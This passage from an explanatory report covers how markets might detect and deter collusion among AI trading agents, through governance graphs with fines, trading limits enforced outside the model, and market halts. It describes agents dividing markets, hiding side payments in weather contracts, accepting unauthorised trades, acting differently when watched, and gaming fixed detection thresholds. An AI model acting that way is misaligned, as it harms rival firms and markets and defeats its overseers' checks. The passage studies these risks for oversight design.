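An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Reid and colleagues suggest checking for this by changing only what the prompt says about monitoring. An agent fails if it turns down a collusive offer when it believes someone is watching but accepts when it believes nobody is. One failure is enough to show that an agent can collude, but passing any number of these tests doesn't rule out collusion.

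A firm cannot run its rivals' agents, so it can test its own agent only against imitations of them. Reid and colleagues therefore propose requiring firms to test their agents together in a simulation. An independent tester could then force one agent to compete harder, as Tran and Yu did, and see whether the others retaliate.

### Governance graphs

A market's operator can also try to make collusion unprofitable. One tool for this is a governance graph, a public rulebook that software can apply. It lists the statuses an agent can have, what moves an agent from one to another, and the penalty attached to each. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Institutional AI* on pairs of language models, each running a firm that made two products. The models could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product.

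After each round, an ordinary program checked the firms' output for signs of such a division. A suspected firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspension from the market. It could regain good standing by competing again. The researchers compared this system with having no rules and with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, with 90 runs for each.

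| Rules | Runs with severe market division | Average severity (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban | 44% | 3.0 |
| Governance graph | 6% | 1.8 |

The graph reduced market division in all six pairings of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the program that issued the fines used much the same measures of concentration that the researchers used to judge success. The models may have learned to keep those figures low without competing much harder. They also still broke the rules often enough to receive 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of what happens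 in real markets.

Such fines deter collusion only if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. For firm A in the metal auction, that gain is $8,000. A fine of 35% of its $12,000 profit, or $4,200, would not deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of the whole $12,000 would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least two in three. The experiment's detector had access to all the output it needed to judge, but a program that monitored only the metal auction would have no data on a private bet on the weather.

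Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, argues that governance graphs would make financial supervision manageable. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and checking one rulebook is easier than examining how every pair might interact. But a rulebook alone does not reveal payments, and a program looking for them would still have to compare accounts with each other. Osmond offers no experiment and acknowledges a gap in decentralised finance, where trades run through shared software and there may be no institution able to impose a penalty.

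It is also unclear how much of the rulebook agents should see. A governance graph is public so that agents can learn what brings a penalty. Reid and colleagues, however, want the trigger levels for automatic limits on shared resources kept secret so that agents cannot game them. A market could publish its rules and penalties but keep the exact detection thresholds secret, although firms would then find it harder to contest a fine.

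### Limits on what an agent may trade

A firm or exchange can also prevent some transfers. It could bar an agent from trading privately with firms that bid against its principal, cap how much the agent can lose, or require a person to approve private contracts.

These limits work better when they are enforced outside the model than when they are written in its prompt. In a test that Ren and colleagues describe, an agent with rules in its prompt accepted 20 of 36 unauthorised trades. In another design, the agent could only propose trades, and a separate program checked its authority and any approvals. That design accepted none of the 36 and still allowed all eight legitimate trades. The test was small and shows only that the mechanism works.

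Suppose firm A's agent may not risk more than $5,000 a month on any one counterparty. Because it could lose 60 cents on each weather contract, it could sell B's agent at most 8,333 of them a month, which would transfer about $833 on average. Paying the full $8,000 would take ten months. By then, monthly auctions would have created nine more debts, and investigators would have ten trades to examine.

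Limits like these also obstruct honest trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) had language models act as market makers in a simulated exchange. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed about 15% less two-sided trading under a set of limits on its orders. Most of its rejected orders broke a rule on how many prices it could quote at once, and only about one in ten broke the cap on its total orders. A poorly chosen rule can therefore obstruct more trading than the cap does.

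The limits also removed every alert in that experiment, but only because all the alerts came from agents accidentally trading with themselves, which the limits blocked. Nandi and colleagues point out that an absence of alerts does not prove compliance. They also tried a detector that learned from examples, which caught all 2,400 test cases of a manipulative strategy but flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, honest market maker. None of these tests involved payments between firms.

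A ban on contracts between rivals would do more damage. Companies in a small industry often have good reasons to deal with each other, for example when one has spare metal and another's delivery is late. Offsetting contracts through a bank, like Astoria's hedge, may be the only way to get a price that a lender will accept. A narrower rule could apply only to private contracts in the few weeks around an auction. An agent could still hedge against the weather on a busy exchange, where a stranger would take any contract priced at 40 cents.

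For the remaining private contracts, Reid and colleagues recommend human approval of important deals and a waiting period during which a principal can cancel. People can review a few large contracts this way, but not thousands of small trades. Firm A's manager may also be happy to approve the weather trade, because firm A comes out $8,000 ahead. The firm's approval protects it from a disloyal agent, but someone who doesn't share in the gain would need to review the trade to protect the mine.

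### Stopping the whole market

In June 2026 Breeden described the Bank of England's experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The experiments use simulations to learn which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop all trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", and whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. In April, Breeden had told a parliamentary committee that the testing would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

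A market-wide trading halt is poorly suited to stopping collusion because it responds to sharp price movements, whereas a cartel may keep prices unusually steady. It would also prevent everyone else from hedging. Freezing the accounts involved, as OneChicago asked a broker to do in 2014, would affect far fewer people, and a register of agents would help the exchange find other accounts with the same owner. A freeze can still be expensive for an innocent firm that cannot close a losing position, so an exchange should need stronger evidence to freeze an account than to ask for the agent's logs.
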